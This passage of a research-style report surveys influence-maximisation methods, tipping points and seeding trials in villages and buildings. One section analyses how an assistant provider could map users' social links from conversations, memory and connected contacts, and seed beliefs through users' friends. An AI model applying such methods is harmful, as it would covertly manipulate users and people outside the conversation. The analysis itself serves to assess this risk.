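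Achieving the same guarantee with the same kind of loss takes a number of edge queries that grows at most with pn² + √p × n^1.5, apart from logarithms and factors of ε. This bound is useful only for dense networks. A million people with 200 friends each have 100 million links, whereas pn² is 10 billion if p is 1%, so it would be less work to read the full list of links. If p stays fixed as the population grows, any algorithm needs at least a number of edge queries proportional to n² to guarantee a fixed fraction of the best spread in every network, even with a small additive loss. The difficulty arises in a population of equally large, tightly linked groups, a few of which are joined to one another by single links at places the planner doesn't know. Almost any link could be one of these joins, so the planner has to check a fixed share of all links.

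Spread queries also depend on links that run both ways. If a singer influences a million fans who have no influence on her, a trial that starts with a fan never reveals her, and the planner would need on the order of a million trials to find her by chance. Edge queries still work if people say whom they listen to. On most platforms, the singer's public follower count would also reveal her. Less visible sources of influence, such as a small account that several journalists read, would be harder to find.

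### Sampling a network made of communities

Real networks are rarely as awkward as the ones in these proofs. They often consist of communities, groups with many links inside them and few between them. In *Maximizing Influence in an Unknown Social Network*, Wilder, Immorlica and colleagues (2018) used this structure to help shelters choose which homeless young people to train in HIV prevention, so that they could inform their friends. Asking someone about their friends took much less time than the day-long training, but surveying everyone was still too much work.

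Their method, ARISEN, works as follows.

1. Pick people at random. From each one, take a random walk through the network by asking who the person's friends are, moving to one of them at random, and asking again.
2. Use the average number of friends along the walk to estimate the size of the community around the starting person, after correcting for the fact that random walks meet popular people too often.
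3. Give each starting person a weight inversely proportional to the estimated size of their community, since random picks land in large communities more often. Set the weight to zero for all but the k largest communities.
4. Draw the seeds at random according to these weights, which gives each of the large communities a similar chance of receiving one. If one community is much larger than the rest, adjust the weights so that it can receive more.

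For example, suppose there are 1,000 people, and two people are friends with probability 10% if they belong to the same community and 0.5% otherwise. If the people visited on a walk have 24 friends on average, the size s of their community satisfies 0.1s + 0.005(1,000 − s) = 24, so s is 200.

The planner must know the two probabilities beforehand. Wilder and colleagues estimated them from a different network of the same type. The calculation also assumes that all communities are equally dense, so it would overestimate the size of a small group in which everybody knows everybody.

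Wilder and colleagues tested ARISEN on networks of roughly 150 to 1,500 people, including homeless young people in Los Angeles, Indian villages and a group of scientists. By querying 20–35% of the people, it often achieved 20–50% more spread than the best of the simpler methods, which included seeding a random person's best-connected friend.

They also proved a guarantee for random networks made of communities, where the number of queries grows only as the sixth power of log n. For a population of a million, (ln n)⁶ is already about 7 million, so the proof shows savings only in enormous networks. The case for using ARISEN on ordinary networks depends on the test results.

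### Choosing a category instead of individuals

All the methods so far collect information about individuals. *Seeding a Simple Contagion* (Sadler, 2025) proposes using broad categories of people instead. The planner fits a random network in which the chance of a link between two people depends on their categories. The planner then calculates each category's seed multiplier (the number of further adopters per converted seed) and seeds people from the category with the highest one.

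The multiplier counts indirect conversions, so the group with the highest multiplier may not be the one that converts the most people directly. Suppose a converted shopkeeper converts 0.8 customers on average and customers convert nobody, so the shopkeepers' multiplier is 0.8. A converted student converts 0.6 other students on average, each of those converts 0.6 more, and so on. The students' multiplier is 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + … = 1.5, so students are the better seeds.

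More generally, let r(a, b) be the average number of people in category b whom one converted person in category a converts directly. While cascades stay small compared with the population, the multipliers m satisfy

m(a) = Σ r(a, b) × (1 + m(b)), summed over all categories b

Each direct convert counts once and also adds their own category's multiplier. If cascades can reach a large part of the population, the calculation must also allow for people running out of contacts who have not yet adopted. *Multivariate Generating Functions for Information Spread on Multi-Type Random Graphs* (2021) covers this case for epidemics, using group sizes and the rates at which groups mix to calculate how far a large outbreak would spread.

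With 20 categories, a planner has to estimate 400 values of r, regardless of the population's size. The planner could estimate the numbers of contacts that r depends on by asking a sample of people how many others they know in each category, but the chance of persuasion would need separate evidence. Sadler checked the method in simulations on real network data.

The method treats everybody in a category as alike. It cannot pick out one unusually influential student or detect when the seeds it recommends all have the same friends. It will work best when influence differs more between categories than within them.

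### Learning from repeated campaigns

A planner who knows the links but not the activation probabilities can learn those probabilities by seeding people and watching what happens. Perrault, Healey and colleagues (2020) study this problem in *Budgeted Online Influence Maximization*, where "online" means that the learning happens during the campaigns. Their learner starts without the activation probability on each link or the cost of each seed. It still needs a complete map of the network, including the direction of every link, and the network never changes in their setting.

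Each round starts with no adopters. The learner chooses and pays for seeds, then watches the cascade. For each person who adopts, it sees which contacts they converted and which they tried but failed to convert. It learns nothing about the links of people the cascade did not reach. One budget covers all the rounds, so the learner can spend more in some rounds than in others, but each round also has a fixed cost.

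Seeding only the people who look best so far reveals nothing about the others. Perrault and colleagues address this by having the learner use optimistic estimates. In round t, it adds a margin of √(1.5 × ln t / N) to each link's observed success rate, where N is the number of times it has observed that link. It treats a link it has never observed as certain to succeed, and it lowers its estimate of each seed's cost in a similar way. It then builds a seed set greedily to get the most spread per unit of cost under these estimates. If the learner has overrated somebody, seeding them produces observations that correct the estimate.

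These margins can stay wide for a long time. If a link has succeeded in 3 of 100 observed attempts by round 1,000, its measured success rate is 3%, but the margin is 32 percentage points, so the learner treats the rate as 35%.

Perrault and colleagues measure the cost of ignorance by regret:

regret = (1 − 1/e − ε) × F* − F

F* is the expected total number of adoptions, over all rounds, that the best policy could get from the same budget if it knew every probability and cost. F is the learner's expected total. Regret is measured against about 63% of F* because no efficient algorithm can guarantee more, even with full knowledge. For a given network, they proved that regret grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the budget. Raising the budget from 1,000 to a million would double the main term of this limit, so the loss per unit of spending shrinks towards zero as the budget grows.

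The limit also contains large factors that depend on the size of the network. The main experiment simulated up to 10,000 rounds on a part of Facebook with only 333 users and 5,038 links. A platform that distributes thousands of similar posts could collect data on this scale. A campaign to change one belief could not, because people who have changed their minds do not return to their old belief before the next round.

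Learning without the map requires other assumptions. In *Online Influence Maximization with Local Observations* (2018), the learner observes only the immediate surroundings of its seeds. The paper assumes that a new network forms in each round from the same underlying communities, so what the learner finds out about a person's usual number of contacts remains useful in later rounds.

Records of past cascades can sometimes replace new experiments. *The Importance of Communities for Learning to Influence* (2018) presents an algorithm that uses such records to estimate each person's influence and how much that influence overlaps with other people's. The algorithm then picks influential people while trying not to choose several from the same community. Its guarantee relies on the network being made of communities.

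### What feed platforms and assistant providers can observe

A company that runs a social media feed and one that runs an assistant would start from very different information.

| Information | Feed platform | Assistant provider |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows whom | Follows, friendships and replies on its own service | People whom users mention, and any contacts, messages or calendars that users connect |
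| How strong a link is | Logs of who saw whose post and what they did next | Users' remarks about whom they trust or advise |
| Who has adopted | Later posts, clicks and purchases on the service | What users later report or ask about |
| Broad categories | Profiles and past behaviour | Age, job, location and interests that come up in conversation |

The platform is in a similar position to the learner in Perrault and colleagues' model. It has the links, and it logs which friend's post a user saw and whether the user then shared it. This feedback is noisier than in the model, because several friends may have shared the same post, or the user may have tastes similar to the friend's. But the platform can collect it from ordinary activity, without running trial campaigns.

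The platform may still have a map of the wrong network. Wilder and colleagues point out that a person can have hundreds of Facebook friends whom they barely know. Kumar and Sudhir give the example of a new drug, where the links that matter are between doctors who discuss treatments. Even a complete map of Facebook might not contain those links. The platform also cannot directly observe a vote or a conversation at dinner.

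An assistant provider has no friend list, but its users supply pieces of one. Someone who asks how to settle an argument with a sister, or what to write to a colleague, has in effect answered an edge query. Product memory can keep these details from one conversation to the next. Each user describes only the people around them, so joining the pieces requires recognising when two users are talking about the same person. Access to contacts or email would make this much easier, and would also reveal people who do not use the assistant. The provider would then have part of the map, which is similar to the case in *Efficient Influence Maximization Under Network Uncertainty*, where the planner sees one part of the network and knows only the probabilities of several possible structures for the rest.

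Some of the methods need even less information about the network. An assistant could carry out a form of friendship nomination by suggesting that users pass its advice on to a friend, and the provider would not need to know who the friend was. The proof of the friendship paradox assumes that the friend is chosen at random, but users would not choose at random, so the friend might not be better connected than they are. A provider could also use Sadler's method, since conversations reveal many users' categories and surveys can supply the rates at which categories mix. The lack of a friend list is therefore only limited protection against seeding by an assistant.

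The provider's greater difficulty is getting feedback. If a user persuades a friend, the provider finds out only if the user mentions it, or if the friend also uses the assistant and brings it up. The provider could use a model to choose seeds, but without other data it would have little evidence of whether those seeds had influenced anyone.

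## In theory, how much of a population can a few seeds move?

In a simple contagion, where one exposure can be enough to convert someone, the effect of a few seeds depends mainly on the reproduction number R, the average number of further people whom each new adopter converts. If R is below 1, cascades die out and even the best seeds produce a limited number of adopters. If R is above 1, one seed can reach a fixed share of the population, however large the population is. Complex contagion, in which people need reinforcement from several others, also has tipping points, but they depend on the number of seeds and how close together they are.

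### The tipping point at R = 1

Conversions add up along the chain as they did for the students in the previous section. The total, including the seed, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

With R = 0.8, this comes to 5 people. The seed multiplier leaves out the seed, so it is R/(1 − R), or 4. In the first section's city of a million, a system with 1,000 targets needed a multiplier of 199 to move 1% of the residents, which would require an R of 0.995. At R = 0.9, the multiplier is only 9.

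The formula treats the seed as a typical adopter. A seed with D contacts converts about p × D of them directly, and each of those starts a chain of 1/(1 − R) people on average, so the expected total is 1 + pD/(1 − R). A planner who finds seeds with ten times as many contacts can get ten times as many further adopters. But the choice of seeds does not change R, which depends on later adopters.

By the friendship paradox, those people have μ + v/μ contacts on average, where μ is the average for the whole population and v is the variance. One of these contacts is whoever converted them, so in a network with otherwise random links

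R = p × (μ + v/μ − 1)

If everybody has exactly 20 contacts, R reaches 1 when p is about 5%. If the average is 20 but the variance is 1,600, because a few people have hundreds of contacts, R reaches 1 when p is about 1%. Clustering raises the required p, because adopters waste attempts on friends who have already heard from each other.

When R is above 1, a cascade can grow until it runs short of people who have not adopted. To find where it stops, we can again toss the coins for all the links in advance. In a large random network, one cluster of people joined by live links then contains a fixed share z of the population, and all the other clusters are tiny. A person has R live links on average, and is outside the large cluster only if none of them leads into it. If links form independently and everyone is equally likely to have them, the probability of this is e^(−Rz), so

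z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

Seeding anyone in the large cluster converts the whole cluster. A random person belongs to it with probability z, so one random seed reaches a share z of the population with probability z, and otherwise reaches hardly anyone. The table gives the solutions for several values of R.

| R | Average adopters per random seed | Share of people in the large cluster | Random seeds needed for a 95% chance of hitting it |
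|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | no such cluster | – |
| 0.9 | 10 | no such cluster | – |
| 0.99 | 100 | no such cluster | – |
| 1.01 | grows with the population | 2% | 151 |
| 1.1 | grows with the population | 18% | 16 |
| 1.5 | grows with the population | 58% | 4 |
| 2 | grows with the population | 80% | 2 |

Kempe and colleagues found both regimes in simulations on their network of 10,748 physicists, who averaged about ten co-authors each. With an activation probability of 1%, each seed brought in about three other people. With 10%, the first seed reached almost a quarter of the network. Later seeds added little, although the greedy method kept making small gains by picking people the first cascade tended to miss.

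A tenfold increase in the activation probability thus made the first seed hundreds of times more effective. Near the tipping point, much smaller changes can matter. Making a post slightly more visible to the friends of whoever shares it may help an operator more than choosing better seeds.

### When a few more random seeds do as well as the best ones

A planner may not need to choose seeds carefully. In *Just a Few Seeds More*, Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2025) studied the independent cascade model on a broad range of random networks. They found that either seeding a few more people at random produces more spread than choosing the best possible seeds, or even the best seeds produce little spread.

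The 2018 draft of *Just a Few Seeds More* illustrates this with a star, like that of the shopkeeper and her customers but with far more people (the leaves) around the centre. The activation probability is ½. Seeding the centre converts half the leaves on average. A single random seed is almost certainly a leaf, and it converts the centre only half the time, so it achieves about half as much. But the centre gets another chance of converting with every extra leaf that the planner seeds. With x random seeds, the expected spread as a share of the best is about

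1 − (½)ˣ

Two random seeds therefore do 75% as well as the centre, four do 94% as well, and six about 98%, and the planner can choose them without knowing who the centre is.

The general argument uses the same clusters of live links as before.

1. Imagine an omniscient planner who knows in advance which attempts at influence will succeed. This planner puts one seed in each of the largest clusters, which no real planner could do reliably. The result is an upper limit on what the best real choice can achieve.
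2. If R is above 1, one cluster contains a fixed share of the population, while the size of the next largest grows only with the logarithm of the population. Nearly all of the omniscient planner's spread comes from the first seed.
3. Random seeds miss the large cluster only if every one of them falls outside it. With k random seeds, the probability of this is (1 − z)ᵏ, which shrinks quickly as k grows.
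4. If R is below 1, every cluster is small, and a few seeds reach a negligible share of a large population whoever chooses them.

In simulations of a random network of 1,000 people with R = 1.5, Akbarpour and colleagues found that seven random seeds came within 5% of the spread from five seeds chosen by an omniscient planner. When R was 2, the planner's 20 seeds did at most 5% better than 23 random ones. On a part of Facebook with nearly 4,000 users and an activation probability of 5%, ten random seeds outperformed 11 seeds chosen for their central positions, because central people's reach tends to overlap.

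Even in networks with a few extremely well-connected people, a random draw will often include some of their many contacts, who can then convert them, though it will rarely include the well-connected people themselves. If the number of contacts per person is unequal enough for its variance to grow without limit as the population grows, R eventually exceeds 1 for any fixed activation probability.

The number of extra random seeds needed depends on the chance that a random seed sets off the large cascade. If the activation probability in the star is 5% instead of 50%, the centre converts 5% of the leaves, and it takes 59 random seeds to do 95% as well as seeding the centre. Those 59 seeds are still a tiny part of a population of a million, but they could take up a large part of a health programme's budget. Similarly, at R = 1.01 in the table above, a planner needs about 150 random seeds to be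 reasonably sure of reaching the 2% of people in the large cluster. The 2018 draft's simulations also found a narrow range of parameters in which random seeding needed more than a few extra seeds.

Below the tipping point, the choice of seeds can still make a large difference to the number of adopters. Suppose p is 1% and R is 0.5. By the formula 1 + pD/(1 − R), a seed with 20 contacts produces 1.4 adopters in total, while one with 1,000 contacts produces 21. A hundred of the better-connected seeds would therefore produce 2,100 adopters instead of 140. In a population of a million, that is about 0.2%, which the theorem counts as limited spread, but it could decide a close local election.

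Time limits also make the choice of seeds more important. If the star's cascade stops after one step, seeds on random leaves can convert only the centre. In simulations on networks from Indian villages, when spread ended after one or two steps, random seeding needed 3 to 13 extra seeds to match centrally placed ones. When spread ended after four steps, it always needed fewer than seven extra.

One-way influence can be another exception. The 2018 draft extends the result to random networks with one-way links, but in those networks the people who influence many others are not systematically harder to influence. Seeding a singer's fans at random will not convert the singer if she listens to none of them, however many are seeded. Finding people like the singer remains valuable on a platform where a few accounts broadcast to large audiences.

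Network data can also help somebody stop a cascade. In the star, persuading the centre not to pass on a rumour stops it completely, while persuading a few random leaves has almost no effect.

### Behaviour that needs several contacts

The case for random seeding depends on one exposure being enough for someone to adopt. Suppose instead that 1,000 people stand in a ring, each linked to the two nearest people on each side, and that each person adopts only after two of their contacts have.

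A single seed converts nobody, since no one has a second adopting contact. Two adjacent seeds convert everyone. If the seeds are persons 1 and 2, person 3 has links to both and adopts. Person 4 then has links to persons 2 and 3, and so on round the ring in both directions. Two seeds up to four places apart also convert everyone, because at least one person has links to both. If they are five or more places apart in both directions, no one has links to both, so nobody else adopts.

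Two random seeds would be close enough less than 1% of the time, so the planner needs to know who is close to whom. Scattering the seeds to avoid overlap makes sense in a simple contagion, but it is a mistake here.

Spread in this ring does not have diminishing returns. The first seed adds one adopter, itself. A second seed next to the first adds 999. Submodularity would require that second gain to be at most 1, the gain from seeding the same person alone.

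The linear threshold model avoids such jumps by drawing each person's threshold at random. If all four of a person's contacts have a weight of ¼, each one who adopts raises the person's probability of adopting by ¼. With a fixed threshold of ½, the first contact to adopt has no effect and the second always converts the person. Averaging over random thresholds spreads that jump evenly across the contacts, which is why Kempe and colleagues could prove diminishing returns for random thresholds but not for fixed ones.

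Without diminishing returns, the 63% guarantee for greedy choice no longer applies. In the ring with a threshold of two, the greedy method happens to succeed, because after its first pick, adding a nearby person would bring in 999 more adopters. Now suppose each person is linked to the three nearest people on each side and needs three adopting contacts. Three adjacent seeds would still convert all 1,000 people. But after the first pick, every possible second seed adds only itself, so the greedy method ranks them all equally. If it breaks ties at random, about 99% of the time its second seed is too far from the first for any third seed to start a cascade, and it ends with three adopters instead of 1,000.

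In a network with random links, a threshold of two creates a tipping point in the number of seeds. Suppose a million people have 20 contacts each on average, and the planner picks a seeds at random. When t people have adopted, the chance that somebody else has at least two adopting contacts is about (20t/1,000,000)²/2. The cascade therefore stops at the first t that satisfies

t = a + 0.0002 × t²

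With 600 seeds, this gives t ≈ 697, so the seeds bring in fewer than 100 others. With more than about 1,250 seeds, the equation has no solution in the early stage, and the cascade continues until nearly everyone has adopted the behaviour. Below that number, most extra seeds seem to achieve little, and the people running a campaign could easily conclude that the behaviour does not spread.

Simulations with less rigid rules give more mixed results on where to put the seeds. *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (2025) compares seeds in one dense region with seeds scattered across the network. It reports that, under a threshold rule, clustered seeds often start a strong local cascade, while scattered seeds can start several weaker ones at once.

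People may also adopt occasionally after one exposure and more readily after several. *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (2024) models this with a lower chance of adopting below the threshold and a higher chance above it. On clustered networks, seeding a person together with their neighbours worked better than random seeding when the chance of adopting below the threshold was very small. When that chance was larger, random seeding worked better because scattered seeds reach more people who have not yet heard from anyone. On networks with random links, scattered seeds had a slight advantage.

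The kind of contagion depends on the behaviour. One source may be enough to spread a piece of news, while a risky change in farming may take several. *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* (Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues, 2021) found evidence from 200 villages in Malawi that many farmers need to learn about a new technique from more than one person before they adopt it.

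### How large a committed minority has to be

Conventions are a special case of reinforcement, because following one benefits a person only if other people follow it too. A minority that never gives up its alternative might still overturn the convention. Estimates of the necessary size from earlier models and observational studies ranged from 10% to 40% of the population.

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested this with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30.

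1. In each round, the members of a group met in random pairs. Both players in a pair saw the same picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not.
2. Nobody saw what the rest of the group was doing, but every group soon settled on one name.
3. The experimenters then added confederates who always used a different name. The confederates made up less than 25% of five groups and between 25% and 31% of the other five.

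In the five groups with smaller minorities (up to 21%), an average of only 6% of the ordinary participants were using the new name in the final round. In the five groups with larger minorities, 72% to 100% of the ordinary participants switched to it. In one pair of groups, a single additional confederate made the difference between failure and success.

A quarter can be enough because people respond to the partners they happen to meet. In the model that Centola and colleagues fitted to the results, each person chooses the name that would have earned the most with their last 12 or so partners, so they switch if more than half of those partners used the new name. With 12 partners, this would happen about 0.07% of the time if the committed minority is 15% of the population, and about 1.4% of the time if it is 25%. Each person who switches makes others more likely to switch, and above the tipping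 point people switch faster than they switch back. If people remember more partners, chance matters less and the minority has to be larger, but the model's tipping point stays well below 50% even when people remember more than 100 partners.

The 25% figure spread well beyond this experiment. In *Social tipping points are probably overrated*, James Özden criticises the lead author and his university for promoting it with headlines that suggested 25% was enough for large-scale social change. In the paper, Centola and colleagues are more careful, and say they do not expect 25% to be a universal value. Their participants had no attachment to either name and lost money whenever they disagreed with a partner. People deciding whether to change their diet or vote have habits and loyalties, and can often disagree with a neighbour with little consequence. The researchers added a bias towards the established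 convention to their model and found that the minority then needed to be only slightly larger, but they did not test this on people.

Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues (2025), in *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks*, also put the typical tipping point at around 25%, but found that tipping could happen anywhere between 10% and 43%, and might never happen if people were resistant. In simulations of 1,000 people, *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking* reports no diffusion with a committed minority below 19% and fast diffusion above 25%. Between those figures, the delay depended heavily on the share of people the model classes as explorers. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) reviews earlier research and likewise describes thresholds of 20–30% as typical but sensitive to network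 structure and people's memory.

The range is wider still among AI agents. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) reports a similar naming experiment in which all the participants were language models. The share of agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% with Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 67% with Llama-2-70b-Chat, both made by Meta. It depended on which names were competing, because the models collectively preferred some names, and a tiny minority could succeed by promoting one of these. These results do not show how readily people would change their conventions.

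Targeting even 25% of a large human population is closer to the mass route than to seeding. In a city of a million, 250,000 people would have to keep to the new behaviour while almost everyone around them did something else. If they converted the whole city, each would have brought in an average of three others, so the multiplier could not exceed 3.

In a small community, though, 25% can be just a few accounts. If the experiment's result carried over, ten would be enough in a forum with 40 active members. Centola and colleagues point out that governments and other organisations already place confederates in online communities. Anyone who does this supplies the committed minority themselves, so they don't have to convert existing members to form it.

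### When more seeds produce fewer adopters

In the standard models, an extra seed never reduces the spread, so someone with an unlimited budget should seed everyone at once. Iyer and Adamic show in *When Can Overambitious Seeding Cost You?* that this can backfire for products that people use with their friends. Someone who gets a messaging app before any of their friends use it may try it, find nobody there and never come back, but might have stayed if they had received it later.

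Iyer and Adamic, who worked at Facebook, first show this in a simple network. Fifty people in a core all know one another, and each also has one friend in the periphery, who knows nobody else. In each step, people with access try the product with some probability. Those who try it become permanent users if at least one friend is using it in that step. Otherwise, they leave for good.

Suppose each person has a 10% chance of trying the product. If the planner gives access only to the core, there is a 97% chance that at least two people try it in the first step. If they do, they become permanent users, so everyone else in the core has a good first experience whenever they try it. The planner can then open access to the periphery, and all 100 people end up using the product.

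If everybody has access from the start, a person in the periphery and their only friend are equally likely to be the first to try it. About 47% of the time, the person in the periphery goes first, finds nobody there and leaves. In the remaining cases, the friend goes first or both try it in the same step. On average, at most about 76% of the population therefore adopts, compared with at least 97% if the core goes first.

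Iyer and Adamic then ran simulations on real Facebook friendship networks, each made of three communities. In this version, people gradually raised or lowered their use depending on how many friends were active. When initial use was low, giving the product to one community and letting it spread consistently did better than giving it to all three. In some networks, seeding everyone reduced long-run activity by as much as 35–45%. But in one network, seeding everyone did better when initial use was high.

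The losses were much smaller in a threshold model in which people could accept or refuse the product at the start and left permanently if too few friends had it. Seeding everyone typically lowered adoption by a few percentage points or less. When very few people accepted, it could even raise adoption, because the densest part of the network had too few adopters to sustain itself without adopters elsewhere.

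The effect occurs only if people take up the product regardless of whether their friends have it, and if a bad early experience uses up a chance that would have gone better later. Iyer and Adamic expect the losses to shrink if people are willing to try again. The result therefore applies more naturally to a new messaging app than to an opinion, which people can hold alone and reconsider many times. But when a behaviour depends on friends, reaching everyone at once can change fewer people than starting with a well-chosen group.

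## What happened when researchers seeded real communities?

Researchers have seeded villages, apartment buildings and drop-in centres, then checked whether people they had not targeted also changed. In several of these trials some did, but the communities were small and the seeds usually made up at least 5% of the members. The evidence that careful targeting works better than random choice is mixed.

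### Why friends can behave alike without influencing each other

People are usually more likely to adopt something if their friends have adopted it. This alone doesn't show influence, because it happens partly because people tend to choose friends who resemble them.

Suppose half of a town's residents are runners, and everyone's best friend is from their own half. Suppose also that 40% of runners and 5% of the others buy a sports watch, without anyone influencing anyone else. Someone whose best friend has bought the watch still has a 36% chance of owning one, compared with 19% for someone whose best friend has not. Shared surroundings can produce the same pattern, as when two friends live near a shop that is holding a sale.

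Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan estimated the size of this error in *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks* (2009). They studied how a mobile application spread among 27.4 million users of an instant messaging service, matching users who had friends who had adopted it with similar users who had none. They found that earlier methods had overestimated influence by 300–700%. Matching can only account for similarities recorded in the data.

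Studies of seeding can go wrong in a similar way if researchers don't assign the seeds at random. *Evaluating stochastic seeding strategies in networks* (Chin, Eckles and Ugander, 2018) gives the example of a microfinance programme in India that started with village leaders. More people joined in villages where the leaders were more central in the network, but those villages may also have differed in other ways.

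A randomised trial avoids this problem by randomly assigning communities to different kinds of seeding. Friends resemble each other just as much in every group of communities, so any difference too large to be due to chance must come from the seeding. Researchers must compare whole communities because the seeds may influence their neighbours. A trial with thousands of participants may therefore have only a few dozen independent units.

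### The 176 villages in Honduras

The largest of these trials covered 24,702 people in 10,013 households in the western highlands of Honduras. In *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments*, Airoldi and Christakis varied the number of seeds and how they chose them.

1. They mapped each village's network by asking people whom they spent free time with, whom they confided in and who their close friends were.
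2. They randomly assigned each village a share of households to seed: 0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 75 or 100%.
3. In the villages with shares between 5% and 75%, they chose the households either at random or by friendship nomination. Each combination of share and method had 11 villages. Another 22 villages had no seeds, and in a further 22 every household was a seed.
4. Community health workers visited the seeded households every month for 22 months to teach them about maternal and child health, including breastfeeding, the treatment of diarrhoea and preparation for birth.
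5. A separate team, which did not know which households had received visits, surveyed people in all the households before and after the programme. The surveys covered 117 outcomes: 68 items of knowledge, 5 attitudes and 44 practices.

Even among the seeds, who received nearly two years of home visits, the programme had a detectable direct effect on only 33 of the 117 outcomes.

In the main analysis, 18 outcomes showed a spillover effect on households that received no visits, but a figure caption in the same article gives 49, so the number is uncertain. With 117 outcomes, about six would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. However, Airoldi and Christakis tested all the outcomes together and found an overall effect of the programme that chance could not explain.

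The influence spread as far as friends of friends, weakening with distance. Of the 44 practices, 11 showed a significant spillover effect in households directly linked to a seeded one, and 10 did so in households further away.

Two degrees of separation cover much of such a small community. The average village had 57 participating households, with an average of 7.7 close connections each. Seeding 5% of them meant choosing about three households, which together could have had direct links to as many as 23 others. The trial therefore provides good evidence that influence can pass through an intermediary, but little evidence about long cascades in a large population.

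The seeded shares were also large. Across the trial, the researchers selected 3,632 households for visits, or 36% of the total. Even the smallest share, 5%, would mean 50,000 people receiving monthly visits in a city of a million.

### What nomination and partial seeding achieved in Honduras

Airoldi and Christakis conclude that seeding a fraction of a village could have the same effect as seeding all of it. For 113 of the 117 outcomes, partly seeded villages had results close to those of fully seeded ones. But the programme had no detectable direct effect on 84 outcomes, so full seeding produced little or no benefit for partial seeding to match. Some other outcomes had almost no room for improvement. In fully seeded villages, 98.7% of people agreed that a woman should be at least 18 when she has her first child, and the figure was the same in villages where 32% of households were seeded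 at random.

The researchers estimated what share of households each method had to seed to match the effect of seeding every household. Nomination was discernibly more efficient for 34 of the 117 outcomes, and across those 34 alone it needed an average of 7.4 percentage points fewer households. Among unvisited households, the average difference across 113 outcomes was 1.5 percentage points, or less than one household in a village of average size. Nomination's advantage was larger in villages with few seeds.

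They also report that knowledge spread more readily than practice, but on this measure the difference was slight. Nomination was more efficient for 20 of the 68 knowledge outcomes and 13 of the 44 practices, about 30% of each. The average saving was 7.7 percentage points for knowledge and 7.0 for practices. A clearer difference was that practices benefited more than knowledge from a higher seeded share. This would fit behaviour that needs reinforcement from several people, but the trial was not designed to test this.

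Nomination tended to help more for outcomes that were easier to change, with a correlation of 0.20 across all outcomes and 0.44 across practices. This may be because seeds who have not changed their own behaviour or beliefs have less to pass on.

### Vitamins, chlorine and salt

An earlier trial in Honduras kept the share of people seeded at 5%. Kim, Hwong and colleagues (2015), in *Social network targeting to maximise population behaviour change*, introduced multivitamins and chlorine for purifying water to 32 villages with 5,773 participants. For each product, the seeds were chosen at random in nine villages, were nominated friends in another nine, and were the people most often named as contacts in another nine.

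Each seed received the product and four tickets to give to people in other households. Those people could take a ticket to a local shop and, for a small fee, exchange it for the same product. Anyone who did so received four more tickets to pass on, so the researchers could trace the spread for two rounds beyond the seeds.

| Seeds | Vitamin tickets redeemed | Chlorine tickets redeemed |
|---|---|---|
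| Random people | 66.2% | 55.6% |
| Nominated friends | 74.3% | 54.5% |
| People with the most contacts | 61.0% | 55.9% |

Nominated friends did better than random seeds for vitamins but not for chlorine. Their estimated advantage for vitamins was large in the first round of tickets but too small to distinguish from chance in the second. The best-connected people did no better than random seeds for either product, possibly because they shared many of the same friends. Kim and colleagues suggest that vitamins were easier to adopt because villagers already thought well of them and only had to take them, whereas chlorine was a familiar laundry product that they had to learn to use in drinking water.

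At these rates, each packet of four vitamin tickets brought in about three people in the villages with nominated seeds and 2.6 in those with random seeds. These reproduction numbers would be very high for a belief, but people were passing on tickets for a nearly free product, and the tickets ran out after two rounds.

*Algorithms for seeding social networks* (Alexander, Forastiere and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial in Mumbai that promoted iron-fortified salt, which helps prevent anaemia, among 2,491 women in 50 residential buildings. The researchers seeded about 20% of the women in 30 buildings and nobody in the other 20. Of the seeded buildings, ten had random seeds, ten had nominated friends, and ten had pairs of a random woman and one of her friends. Beauticians visited the seeds twice, taught them about anaemia and gave them discount coupons, including six to pass on.

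About five months later, 21.1% of the women in the buildings with nominated friends said they had recently bought the salt. The figure was 21.7% with pairs, 12.7% with random seeds and 6.7% in the buildings without seeds. Most of the buyers in the buildings with nominated friends were seeds, while two-thirds of those in the buildings with pairs were women the beauticians had not visited.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the seed multiplier. Purchases in the unseeded buildings indicate how many women would have bought the salt anyway. With that baseline subtracted, there were about 0.3 extra buyers among the other women for every seed who bought the salt because of the programme when the seeds were nominated friends, and about 1.6 when they were pairs. Estimates based on coupon use are lower, at about 0.1 and 1.0. All of these may be too high, because seeds who didn't buy the salt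 could still pass on coupons. Even the highest is far below the multiplier of 199 that the system in the first section needed to move 1% of a city with 1,000 targets.

Pairs may have worked through reinforcement. Women with two seeded contacts were more likely to adopt than women with one, and the estimates were highest when the two contacts knew each other, though this difference was not statistically significant. The evidence that either method beat random seeding is incomplete, because nominated friends had a significant advantage only in coupon use and pairs only in purchases. Both measures relied on women's own reports, and the company that sells the salt paid for the programme.

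### Two farmers in each village

The trial in Malawi used the fewest seeds. Beaman and colleagues worked with the government's farm advisers to train two farmers in each of 200 villages in pit planting, a way of growing maize in dry areas that had raised yields by 40–100% in controlled tests. In 50 villages, the advisers chose the two farmers in their usual way. In the others, the researchers chose them using a model of how the technique might spread.

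- In 50 villages, the model assumed that farmers needed to hear from two people, and it usually picked two central farmers.
- In another 50, it assumed that one source was enough, and it usually picked one central farmer and one nearer the edge of the network.
- In the last 50, it used the locations of people's homes in place of a network map, and it usually picked two farmers who were close to each other but not central.

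Within three years, adoption rose from zero to about 11% in the villages with two central seeds. It was about three percentage points lower where the advisers had chosen the seeds, a difference that was statistically significant only in the second year. More strikingly, in 45% of the villages where the advisers chose, nobody except the trained farmers had adopted the technique after three years. With two central seeds, the chance that at least one other person adopted it was 56% higher, which implies a chance of about 86%, compared with 55%.

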